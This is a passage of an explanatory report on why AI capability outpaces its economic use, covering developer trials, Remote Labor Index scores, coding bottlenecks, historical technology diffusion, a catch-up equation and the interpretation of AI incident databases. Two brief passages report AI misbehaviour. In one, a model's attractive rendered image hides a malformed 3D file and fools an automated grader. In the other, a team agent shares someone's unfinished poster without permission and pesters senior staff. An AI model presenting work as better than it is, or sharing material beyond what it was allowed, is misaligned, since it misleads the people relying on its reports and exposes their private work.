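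METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It is probably right about the direction of the bias, because few people would mistake a two-hour job for a 20-hour one. But if developers can't tell which tasks AI speeds up, holding back the tasks they most want to use AI for would bias the result much less. Developers in the earlier trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time, and a developer may refuse to work without AI because it makes the work less tiring, even if it isn't faster. The size of the bias is unknown, especially as developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

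It's unclear whether better models or more capable agents caused the change from a slowdown to a probable speedup, because developers got both over the same months and had also started to choose different tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

Some benchmarks come much closer to paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and data visualisations. Each came with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, at an average cost of $633. Three evaluators judge each AI attempt, which passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's attempt passes.

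In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. By November 2026, the best agent automated 41.3% of the projects.

| Model | Automation rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Original tests, October 2025 |
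| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | More time and software than in the original tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Mid-2026 set-up, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Mid-2026 set-up, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Mid-2026 set-up, $150 per project |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic's November 2026 comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic's November 2026 comparison |
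| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic's November 2026 comparison |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic's November 2026 comparison |

Better set-ups explain part of the rise in scores on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the original tests gave models one hour and little preinstalled software, so the first scores were probably too low. The evaluators had fixed much of this by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only 3.75% on the RLI leaderboard, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original tests. A newer model and a better set-up together therefore added less than two percentage points, which makes it unlikely that more time and software would have revealed much greater ability.

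Mazeika and colleagues also compared two harnesses on the same model. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with a command-line harness and 0.8% with one that operated a graphical desktop. The better harness doubled the score, but only from two projects to four.

The mid-2026 set-up was much more generous. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work. Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 there. The two models had similar but not identical conditions. Fable's budget in dollars was three times as large, although this partly made up for its higher price per token.

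The largest jump in the automation rate was the most recent one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for that model and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, although the newer model wasn't running at its highest effort setting. If both had the same harness and budget, changing the model more than doubled the rate, as we would expect if Fable 5.1 lacked the capability.

Running GPT-5 in the newest set-up would test this directly. A score of around 4% would confirm that GPT-5 lacked the ability, while a score of 20% would mean that poor tools had been holding it back. On present evidence, missing capability probably explains much of the shortfall in 2025. Slow adoption was not the main reason for the lack of fully automated freelance work that autumn, because the best agent tested failed at 39 projects out of 40. By November 2026, slow adoption had become a far more plausible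 explanation.

Even a model that can do the work may not be worth using. With a $150 cap on computing per attempt and a 15.8% automation rate, Fable 5 could cost up to $949 for each acceptable project (150/0.158), compared with $633 for the average professional. Someone would also have to sort the good projects from the bad ones. If the automation rate rose to 41.3%, the maximum would fall to $363, and people who had sensibly declined to use AI could then be missing an opportunity.

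The work is hard enough to check that AI graders get it badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human ratings of earlier models, then tried it on newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a grader could only notice by opening the 3D file. This is an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, since automated scoring made the model look much more useful than it was.

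The index also has validity problems. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, and each brief contains everything the model needs. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI can take over whole jobs.

### Faster coding and the work around it

At some companies, AI has clearly raised output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers have accepted. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

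Not all of this increase was necessarily due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level made developers' output about 1.46 times as high. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The true effect is probably between 1.46 and 2.09.

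Gains in developers' output followed AI use more closely than model releases. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the heaviest quarter of users eventually produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. AI users didn't gain clearly more than non-users after any of three major model releases. This pattern fits unused capability, but productive developers may simply use AI more, and so few people still worked without it that the study could easily have missed the benefit of a new model.

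Developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. The difference may help explain METR's first result, which came from large projects about ten years old on average. A model can lack the capability an old project needs even when it has unused capability in a new one.

The extra code then had to pass through review. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company relied more on automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure can miss defects that take longer to appear.

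Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain overall. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

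1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose coding is 30% of a 100-hour job and becomes five times faster. Coding now takes 6 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the whole job takes 76 hours and is 1.32 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take 70 hours and be only 1.43 times faster.

The gain shrinks further if faster coding creates more work elsewhere. Suppose 20 of the other 70 hours are for review, and the AI's code takes twice as long to review. The total is then 6 + 40 + 50 = 96 hours, so almost all of the gain is gone. The developers could truthfully report writing code five times faster, but their customers would hardly notice a difference.

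The same formula can reproduce the figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang. If coding became 2.8 times faster and made up about 36% of the work, the whole process would be 1.3 times faster. But the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in coding activity, which is the top of their range and isn't the same as an increase in coding speed, so the match doesn't prove that there was a bottleneck. The extra code may also have been worth little, in which case faster review would not produce many more useful releases.

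Analysts who look only at finished products can misjudge a new model. If review is the bottleneck, a much better coding model will barely change the number of releases, so the model will seem to have no new capability. Analysts need to measure both the stage that AI speeds up and the final output, then add capacity at the slowest stage while keeping the model fixed.

### Matching symptoms to tests

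| Symptom | Likely causes | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well on benchmarks, but professionals gain little | The benchmark is unlike their work, or the model lacks the tools and information it needs | Have professionals do real tasks with and without AI at random, then repeat with better tools and information |
| People try the model and stop using it | It makes too many mistakes, or checking its work takes too long | Try a newer model in the same harness, then the old model with better checking tools, and record the time spent checking |
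| Users report large time savings that a trial doesn't find | They misjudge the savings, or they keep the most suitable tasks out of the trial | Give everyone a fixed set of tasks and pay enough for them to finish without AI |
| Heavy users gain much more than light users | Use improves results, or productive people use AI more | Give training and larger budgets to a random group |
| Scores jump when a new model comes out | The model has new abilities, or it had a better harness and a larger budget | Run the old model in the new set-up and the new model in the old one |
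| Coding output rises much faster than releases | Another stage is the bottleneck, or the extra code has little value | Keep the model fixed, add review and testing capacity, and count releases and their users |

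## Forecasting how fast use will catch up

Analysts who establish that part of the gap is unused capability still need to know how quickly people will put it to use. Economists have studied similar delays with steam engines, electric motors and computers, and some of those delays lasted decades. Some people expect AI to repeat the pattern, while others expect it to spread much faster because it needs little new equipment, its price is falling unusually fast, and AI agents can do some of the work of installing it.

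### Why general-purpose technologies pay off late

In *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) described a general-purpose technology as one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those industries more worthwhile. The third property explains much of the delay. A toolmaker has little reason to design machines with built-in motors until motors are cheap and reliable, and a motor maker has less reason to improve them until such machines exist. Neither is paid for the benefit its inventions bring the other, so both invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole.

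AI adoption can stall when users and suppliers wait for each other. A model that can draft discharge letters is of little use to a hospital until the supplier of its records system builds a safe way for the model to read the records, and the supplier may wait until enough hospitals ask for one.

Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, describe the resulting growth as a cycle with two phases. In the first, people invest in complementary inputs while output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only in the second, once enough of those inputs exist. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists what may have to change: buildings and equipment, workers' skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind. He thinks these changes typically take decades. He also warns that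 some of the investment will go into approaches that fail, so a long delay doesn't guarantee large gains.

### Electric motors in factories

The standard example is the electrification of US factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a roomful of machines. Owners also built their factories with many floors around the central engine, according to the History News Network.

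Electric motors probably entered factories in 1883. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill got cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor didn't change. For plants that used a lot of power, steam usually remained cheaper.

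Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Without long shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order the work required. That made the production line practical, but it also meant new buildings, new jobs and new ways of managing them. Some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. Most of the productivity gain came late in that period. Devine reports that output per hour of labour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. In the figures he reproduces, factories made 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work.

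Paul David made this history famous among economists by comparing it with computers, first in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) and then in a short 1990 paper. In 1987, Robert Solow had remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric generators. The comparison held up fairly well. US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, as David had thought it might, though it slowed again about a decade later.

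Two successes are a small sample, though, and they differ. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more broadly than information technology, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. US factory owners also had reasons besides electrification to reorganise after the First World War. For instance, falling immigration made labour scarcer.

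### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can look worse than it is while firms reorganise. A company that spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its procedures produces less to sell, but the national accounts mostly don't count the skills and procedures it gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, call these uncounted assets intangible capital. Measured productivity growth is too low early on, when statisticians miss the investment, and too high later, when the uncounted assets help produce goods that statisticians do count.

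Their formula for the error is

g\* − g = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g_Iⱼ − g_K)

where the sum runs over kinds of capital j, such as software or computers.

- g\* is the true growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain, and g is the measured growth.
- zⱼ is the market price of a unit of capital, and λⱼ is what the unit is worth to the firm once installed, including the training and reorganisation that go with it. If λⱼ/zⱼ is 3, each dollar of recorded investment comes with two dollars that nobody records.
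- zⱼIⱼ/Y is recorded investment in that kind of capital as a share of output.
- g_Iⱼ is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

The last term produces the J shape. If firms spend 1% of output on AI, λ/z is 3, and investment grows by 40% a year while the capital stock grows by 10%, then true productivity growth exceeds measured growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points. Years later, investment might be 3% of output and growing by only 5% a year while the stock grows by 15%. The error is then 2 × 0.03 × (−0.10), or −0.6 percentage points, which means measured growth is too high. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error is zero.

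Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, with this adjustment, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, mainly because of software. The effect of AI was still small. Explaining that year's whole shortfall in output would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar of recorded AI spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible because an earlier study had valued computer investment at up to $11.80 per recorded dollar.

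The theory can explain flat productivity in 2026, but so could AI being less useful than expected. A firm that wastes a year on a useless reorganisation shows the same early dip as one that spends the year well. The usual method of finding intangible capital doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because it infers that capital from share prices, and investors' excess optimism about AI would look like intangible capital too.

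The J-curve also requires firms to be making the hidden investment. Buying chatbot subscriptions and using them for an hour or two a week creates very little of it. Analysts who use the J-curve to explain a year with little measured impact should check whether firms spent money and staff time on redesigning work, because without that investment there is no delayed gain to expect.

### How long adoption has taken

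*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Lags were shorter for newer technologies, a trend that began well before the digital era.

On that measure, AI hardly has a lag, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But a technology can arrive quickly and still see little use. In later work, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they use them. So the shorter lags are good evidence that first use of AI will come early, but much weaker evidence about when AI will do a large share of the work.

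The same distinction matters in the dispute over how fast AI is spreading now. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. They don't accept that AI is spreading faster, because a computer cost far more than a chatbot and most people in the AI survey used AI infrequently. Measured by hours of use, AI could even be spreading more slowly.

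*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, rejects the comparison with computers and instead compares AI with smartphones, search and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. It also points out that a survey of adults leaves out firms that build models into their own software. Search and smartphones are good guides to personal use, because people took them up without having to redesign their employers' procedures. Electricity and office computers are better guides to production, where the large economic effects would come from. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. Its main disagreement is over whether slow diffusion makes AI a normal technology.

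### Speed limits on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that several limits, the strongest of which is safety, will keep AI from spreading faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these tools use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and they found no modern ones such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. A major reason is that it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation.

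Regulation often enforces this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Regulators can also slow a technology that has already spread. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

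Other limits apply even where mistakes do little harm. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down. Staff may know that one customer always pays late, or that a certain form goes to a certain person, and an AI system can't learn this by reading. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy stop firms from pooling what they learn, so many may have to work out the same things separately. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, as with drugs or economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let these experiments speed up much.

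These arguments explain why adoption takes time, but they don't establish how long. An undocumented rule about late payers, for example, might take an afternoon to write down. The case that adoption will take decades rests mostly on how slowly electricity and computers were adopted, so it holds only to the extent that AI resembles them.

### Existing devices and falling prices

The most obvious difference is that AI needs little new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, string wires and perhaps put up a new building, while an accountant in 2026 can start using AI by opening a web browser. Some uses may even stop needing a distant data centre. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on ordinary benchmarks. But agents that run for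 hours need far more computing than a chatbot, and a single home computer can't supply enough for a whole office.

Falling prices reduce this problem quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. By their comparison, AI has been getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973.

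The 13-fold rate is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures it since 2023, and the evidence for earlier years is coarser. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so people waiting for an already cheap ability to become cheaper will see a slower decline. Estimates also vary between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

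Heavy use would be impossible for most people without this price decline. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. At that rate, 160 million US workers would use $384 billion a day, several times the country's daily output. If prices fell 13-fold each year, the same use would cost $185 per worker per day after one year and about $14 after two. At $14, the whole workforce's use would still cost roughly $570 billion a year, but a firm could afford it for many of its staff.

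But a 13-fold fall in the price of computing doesn't make finished work 13 times cheaper. In the comments on Roodman and Bye's article, one reader distinguished the price of cognition from the price of trust, which includes retries, checks and a person's approval. A job that needs $60 of computing and $40 of checking costs $100. A year later, the computing costs less than $5, but the job still costs almost $45, and it can't fall below $40 unless checking also gets cheaper. Another reader asked how much of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss. If a large part does, prices could rise again when investors want their money back.

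### Can agents do the integration?

A more radical reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can help with its own adoption. Firms often put off new technology because connecting it to old software is slow and expensive. If agents can write the connecting code, convert old data and update old programs, one of the largest delays should shrink.

Engineers put this idea to a hard test in 2026 by having agents rewrite very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

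GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines, took about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Nobody rebuilt the program by hand for comparison, so the time saved is only that engineer's estimate. GitHub and Anthropic also both have an interest in a good result, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.

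Despite those doubts, the rewrites are strong evidence that agents can remove a technical obstacle. Software teams have long avoided full rewrites because they are slow and often fail. A bank that has put off replacing an old system for 20 years has a better reason to try now.

But rewriting is close to the ideal task for an agent. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. The owners could also make the decision themselves, without asking customers to work differently. Most integration lacks these advantages. When a hospital changes how it admits patients, no existing program defines the right answer, and nurses, insurers and regulators all have a say. The rewrites suggest that agents can greatly speed up the software-writing part of integration, but give little reason to expect the same speedup in the rest.

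Accounts from inside companies suggest that when AI makes only the technical part of the work easier, the rest can limit the firm's gains. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives at firms that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him the same story. A few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. But the firm as a whole doesn't see a boom. The small teams clash with the legal, marketing and sales departments, and managers argue about how to coordinate the work.

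These are executives' impressions, and there is reason to doubt the multiples. In a firm of 1,000 people, nine employees who each become 20 times as productive add the output of 171 more. If all that output were useful, the firm would produce 17% more, yet most executives report no effect on productivity. Either the true multiples are much lower, or the teams' work is held up before it reaches customers, or the work has little value. Mollick's account favours the second explanation, which also fits the software company where developers' output doubled and reviewers became overloaded.

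Mollick blames much of the problem on the products. Today's AI systems serve one person at a time, so a company that gives AI to 10,000 people has 10,000 private accounts. Attempts to make AI a member of a team have gone less smoothly. He describes a study in which Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also shared a link to someone's unfinished poster that they hadn't wanted anyone to see, and kept contacting senior people about minor problems.

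The agent's social mistakes come from a missing capability rather than slow adoption, so a better model might correct them within a year. But a better model could worsen the arguments between departments, because those are about who has authority and whose job is safe. Companies may also never settle these arguments and instead lose to new competitors that don't have them. A three-person team that can't get its work past the legal department can leave and start a competitor without one, much as manufacturers in the 1920s could build a new factory around the production line from the start.

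### A simple model of catching up

These arguments pull in different directions, so it helps to have an equation that shows how they interact. Let F be the share of work for which existing AI is good enough and cheap enough, and U the share for which people actually use it. Use then moves toward feasible use at a rate k:

dU/dt = k(F − U)

With k at 0.5 per year, use at any moment grows at an annual rate equal to half the remaining gap. If F stayed constant, growth would slow as the gap narrowed, so about 39% of the gap would close in one year and half in 1.4 years.

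F rises as AI improves. If it grows by 10 percentage points a year, the gap widens until U is growing just as fast, which happens when k(F − U) = 10. With k at 0.5, the gap settles at 20 points, and use then trails capability by 1/k, or two years. An observer who sees only U would see steady growth and no sign of a backlog.

If k doubles to 1, perhaps because agents start to handle integration, use at first grows by 20 points a year instead of 10, even though AI models improve no faster than before. This growth slows as the gap shrinks. Use rises by about 16 points in the first year, and the gap eventually settles at 10 points.

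A sudden improvement in AI could produce a similar surge. If F jumped by 20 points while k stayed at 0.5, the gap would be 40 points and use would again grow by 20 points a year at first. To tell which has happened, an analyst has to measure F separately. Under the same equation, if AI stopped improving when the gap was 20 points, use would still rise by about 8 points in the next year.

### What would set k

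If F is known and constant, two measurements of use are enough to calculate k:

k = ln[(F − U₀)/(F − U₁)] / t

where U₀ and U₁ are use at the start and end of a period of t years. The table applies this to Damron's figures for electricity and to the Census Bureau's count of US businesses that use AI, which rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months.

| Case | Assumed F | k per year | Delay, 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
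| Electricity's share of US factory power, 1900–1930 | 100% | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Share of US businesses using AI, 2025–26 | 100% | 0.10 | 10 years |
| The same | 50% | 0.28 | 3.6 years |

None of these is a good estimate of k for AI at work. The Census figure counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only once every two weeks, so it tracks first use rather than the share of work done with AI. The last two rows use the same data, but changing the assumed ceiling from 100% to 50% makes adoption look almost three times as fast.

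Better evidence would come from holding the AI model fixed. A developer could publish how work-related use of one model changes in the months after release, among customers who had it from the start and don't yet have a successor. Firms could also introduce the same agent in randomly chosen departments, give some of them help with reorganisation, and record how long each takes to reach a stable level of use. The first study would measure the current k, and the second would measure how far k can rise. Estimating F would require trials with professionals.

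Expert surveys are a poor guide to how fast use will catch up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is very weak evidence of how long deployment will take, although the paper treats the second date as including economic deployment. The gap mostly reflects whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations.

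### Where the model breaks down

In the simple equation, use grows fastest at the beginning, when the gap is widest. Use of real technologies usually grows slowly at first, because people copy their neighbours and few neighbours have adopted the technology yet. A common alternative is dU/dt = kU(1 − U/F), which produces an S-shaped curve. With F at 80%, U at 5% and k at 0.5, use grows by 37.5 points a year in the simple equation and by only 2.3 in the S-shaped one. The simple equation is reasonable once a technology is familiar everywhere, but badly wrong before that.

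A single k also hides differences between industries. If half the economy had a k of 1 and the other half a k of 0.05, and both started with a gap of 40 points and a constant F, the average gap would shrink by almost 14 points in the first year and by less than 6 in the second. The first-year decline is about what a k of 0.4 everywhere would produce. Someone who extrapolated from it would expect the gap to close soon, but most of the remaining gap would be in the slow half and would take decades to close.

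F and U aren't independent either. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, use encourages further inventions, which make more use feasible. Users also find abilities in released models that testers missed, so F can rise with no new release. F can also fall if a serious accident leads a regulator to forbid something people were already doing. U measures a share of work, not its importance, so an extra percentage point of use in drafting emails will affect the economy and the risks much less than an extra point in running power stations.

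### Signs that a backlog is about to clear

A surge in use should be easiest to see coming in the things that hold use back. Several changes would suggest that k is about to rise:

- Use of an existing AI model keeps growing quickly among customers whose access and prices haven't changed.
- The full cost of an acceptable result, including checking and failed attempts, falls below what a person charges.
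- Typical firms connect agents to their own data and tools as widely as the leading firms already do.
- Firms add capacity at the slowest stage, for example by automating review, and their final output rises along with the number of drafts.
- Insurers start to cover work done by agents, or a regulator approves a whole class of uses instead of one product at a time.
- Small new companies take customers from large old ones.

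A few of these at once would be stronger evidence than any one alone. Growing use by itself is ambiguous because it could come from a higher F, and a fall in cost matters only where cost was the obstacle.

Waiting for use to rise is reasonable only for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose triggers in advance and match them to each decision. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses and productivity figures, but safety measures should respond to what AI can do. Their examples include AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent come close to the first trigger, although engineers supervised both. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, about half the level in the second.

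### Where law and physical work keep use low

AI use is likely to keep spreading slowly in medicine, criminal justice, credit and child protection. Mistakes in these fields can do serious harm, someone is legally responsible for them, and regulators often require evidence that takes years to gather. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to continue in such work, and they are probably right about official systems that make decisions. The limits are weaker for private use, since a doctor or social worker can ask a chatbot a question without a regulator's approval, and no official count will include it.

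Legal limits can also end abruptly. If F grows by 10 points a year in an industry where the rules hold k at 0.02, the gap reaches about 48 points after five years. If a new law then raises k to 0.5, use starts to grow by 24 points a year, even though the industry's staff have had very little practice with AI. Forecasters who ignore slow sectors may therefore miss the sharpest changes.

Physical work is less prone to such jumps. For cooks, builders and care workers, F is low because a language model can plan a meal or a scaffold but can't do the physical work. Better robots would raise F, but k would stay low for some time. Somebody has to manufacture, install and maintain each machine, and many owners will wait until their current equipment wears out, as factory owners did with their line shafts.

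## Reading AI incident records when use is limited

A clean record in an industry that hardly uses AI is weak evidence of safety. To learn more from it, analysts need to know who files the reports and how much the industry used AI in situations where accidents could have happened.

### Who reports and what counts

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to Our World in Data. It consists mostly of press reports that specialists and members of the public submit. Editors group all reports of an event under one number, and these numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

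Growth in that total partly reflects what the editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly summary by one of the editors, reports that the database gained 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that (Atherton, 2026). Atherton explains that the latest batch, 36% larger than the one before, includes a concentrated collection of reporting from Kosovo and some entries that came from working through older stories. In the previous quarter, Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed.

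Editors also revise the counts for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. Because entries lag behind events, the count for the latest year is usually lower than it will be once editors have added the late entries.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference probably comes from automation and from the inclusion of hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but haven't. One entry from that week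 is a Chinese minister's warning that AI threatens national security.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database. Language models classify the entries because there are too many reports for people to review, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The same trend in two of these collections is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the tracker inherits every gap in the database, and both the database and the OECD monitor depend on the press.

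### Press attention and duplicate reports

Journalists cover what is new, so a kind of accident can disappear from the news while becoming more common. The first lawyer to cite a case invented by a chatbot made headlines around the world, but the hundredth may get only a paragraph in a local paper or no coverage.

The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This fall is not reassuring, because the share can fall while incidents increase. If incidents rose from 400 to 600 a month while all AI stories rose from 10,000 to 20,000, the share would fall from 4% to 3%. The share depends heavily on how much journalists write about topics unrelated to safety, such as product launches and stock prices.

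Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. If the software doesn't link articles in three languages about the same event, it counts three events. This happens most with famous cases, so a single scandal can look like a surge in incidents. A trend line that crosses November 2024 may also partly reflect a change of method, because the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate procedure for incidents from before that month.

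### Counts need a denominator

Even a perfect count would not show whether AI was becoming safer, because it leaves out how much people use it. The number of recorded incidents, N, is roughly

N = U × r × q

where U is the number of uses, r is the chance that a use causes an incident, and q is the chance that somebody records it. Safety is mostly about r, but r can't be worked out from N alone.

Reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026). AI could have become safer or more dangerous over that period, depending on how fast use grew. If recording stayed the same and use doubled each year, incidents per use fell by a quarter each year (1.5/2 = 0.75). If use grew by only 25% a year, incidents per use rose by a fifth each year (1.5/1.25 = 1.2).

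The denominator of an incident rate also has to match the harm being measured. The *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of at least 700 million weekly users is a reasonable starting point for estimating the rate of bad medical advice from chatbots, but it is nearly useless for harm by agents that can move money, because few of those users have given a model access to a bank account.

Suppose that in one month a company's customers hold 1 million conversations with a chatbot and run 1,000 agent sessions with access to payments. Two incidents occur, both in agent sessions. The overall rate is only about 2 per million, but the rate for agent sessions is 2 per thousand. If customers run 100,000 agent sessions the next month, total use grows by only about 10%, but at that rate the company should expect 200 incidents.

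AI developers have the logs to calculate such rates but seldom publish them. Aviation and road safety are easier to study because regulators know roughly how many flights take off and how many miles people drive. AI has no agreed measure of use, and it isn't obvious what the measure should be. Hours of agent work are more informative than a count of users, but an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet carries much less risk than an hour with access to a power station's controls.

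### What mandatory reporting adds

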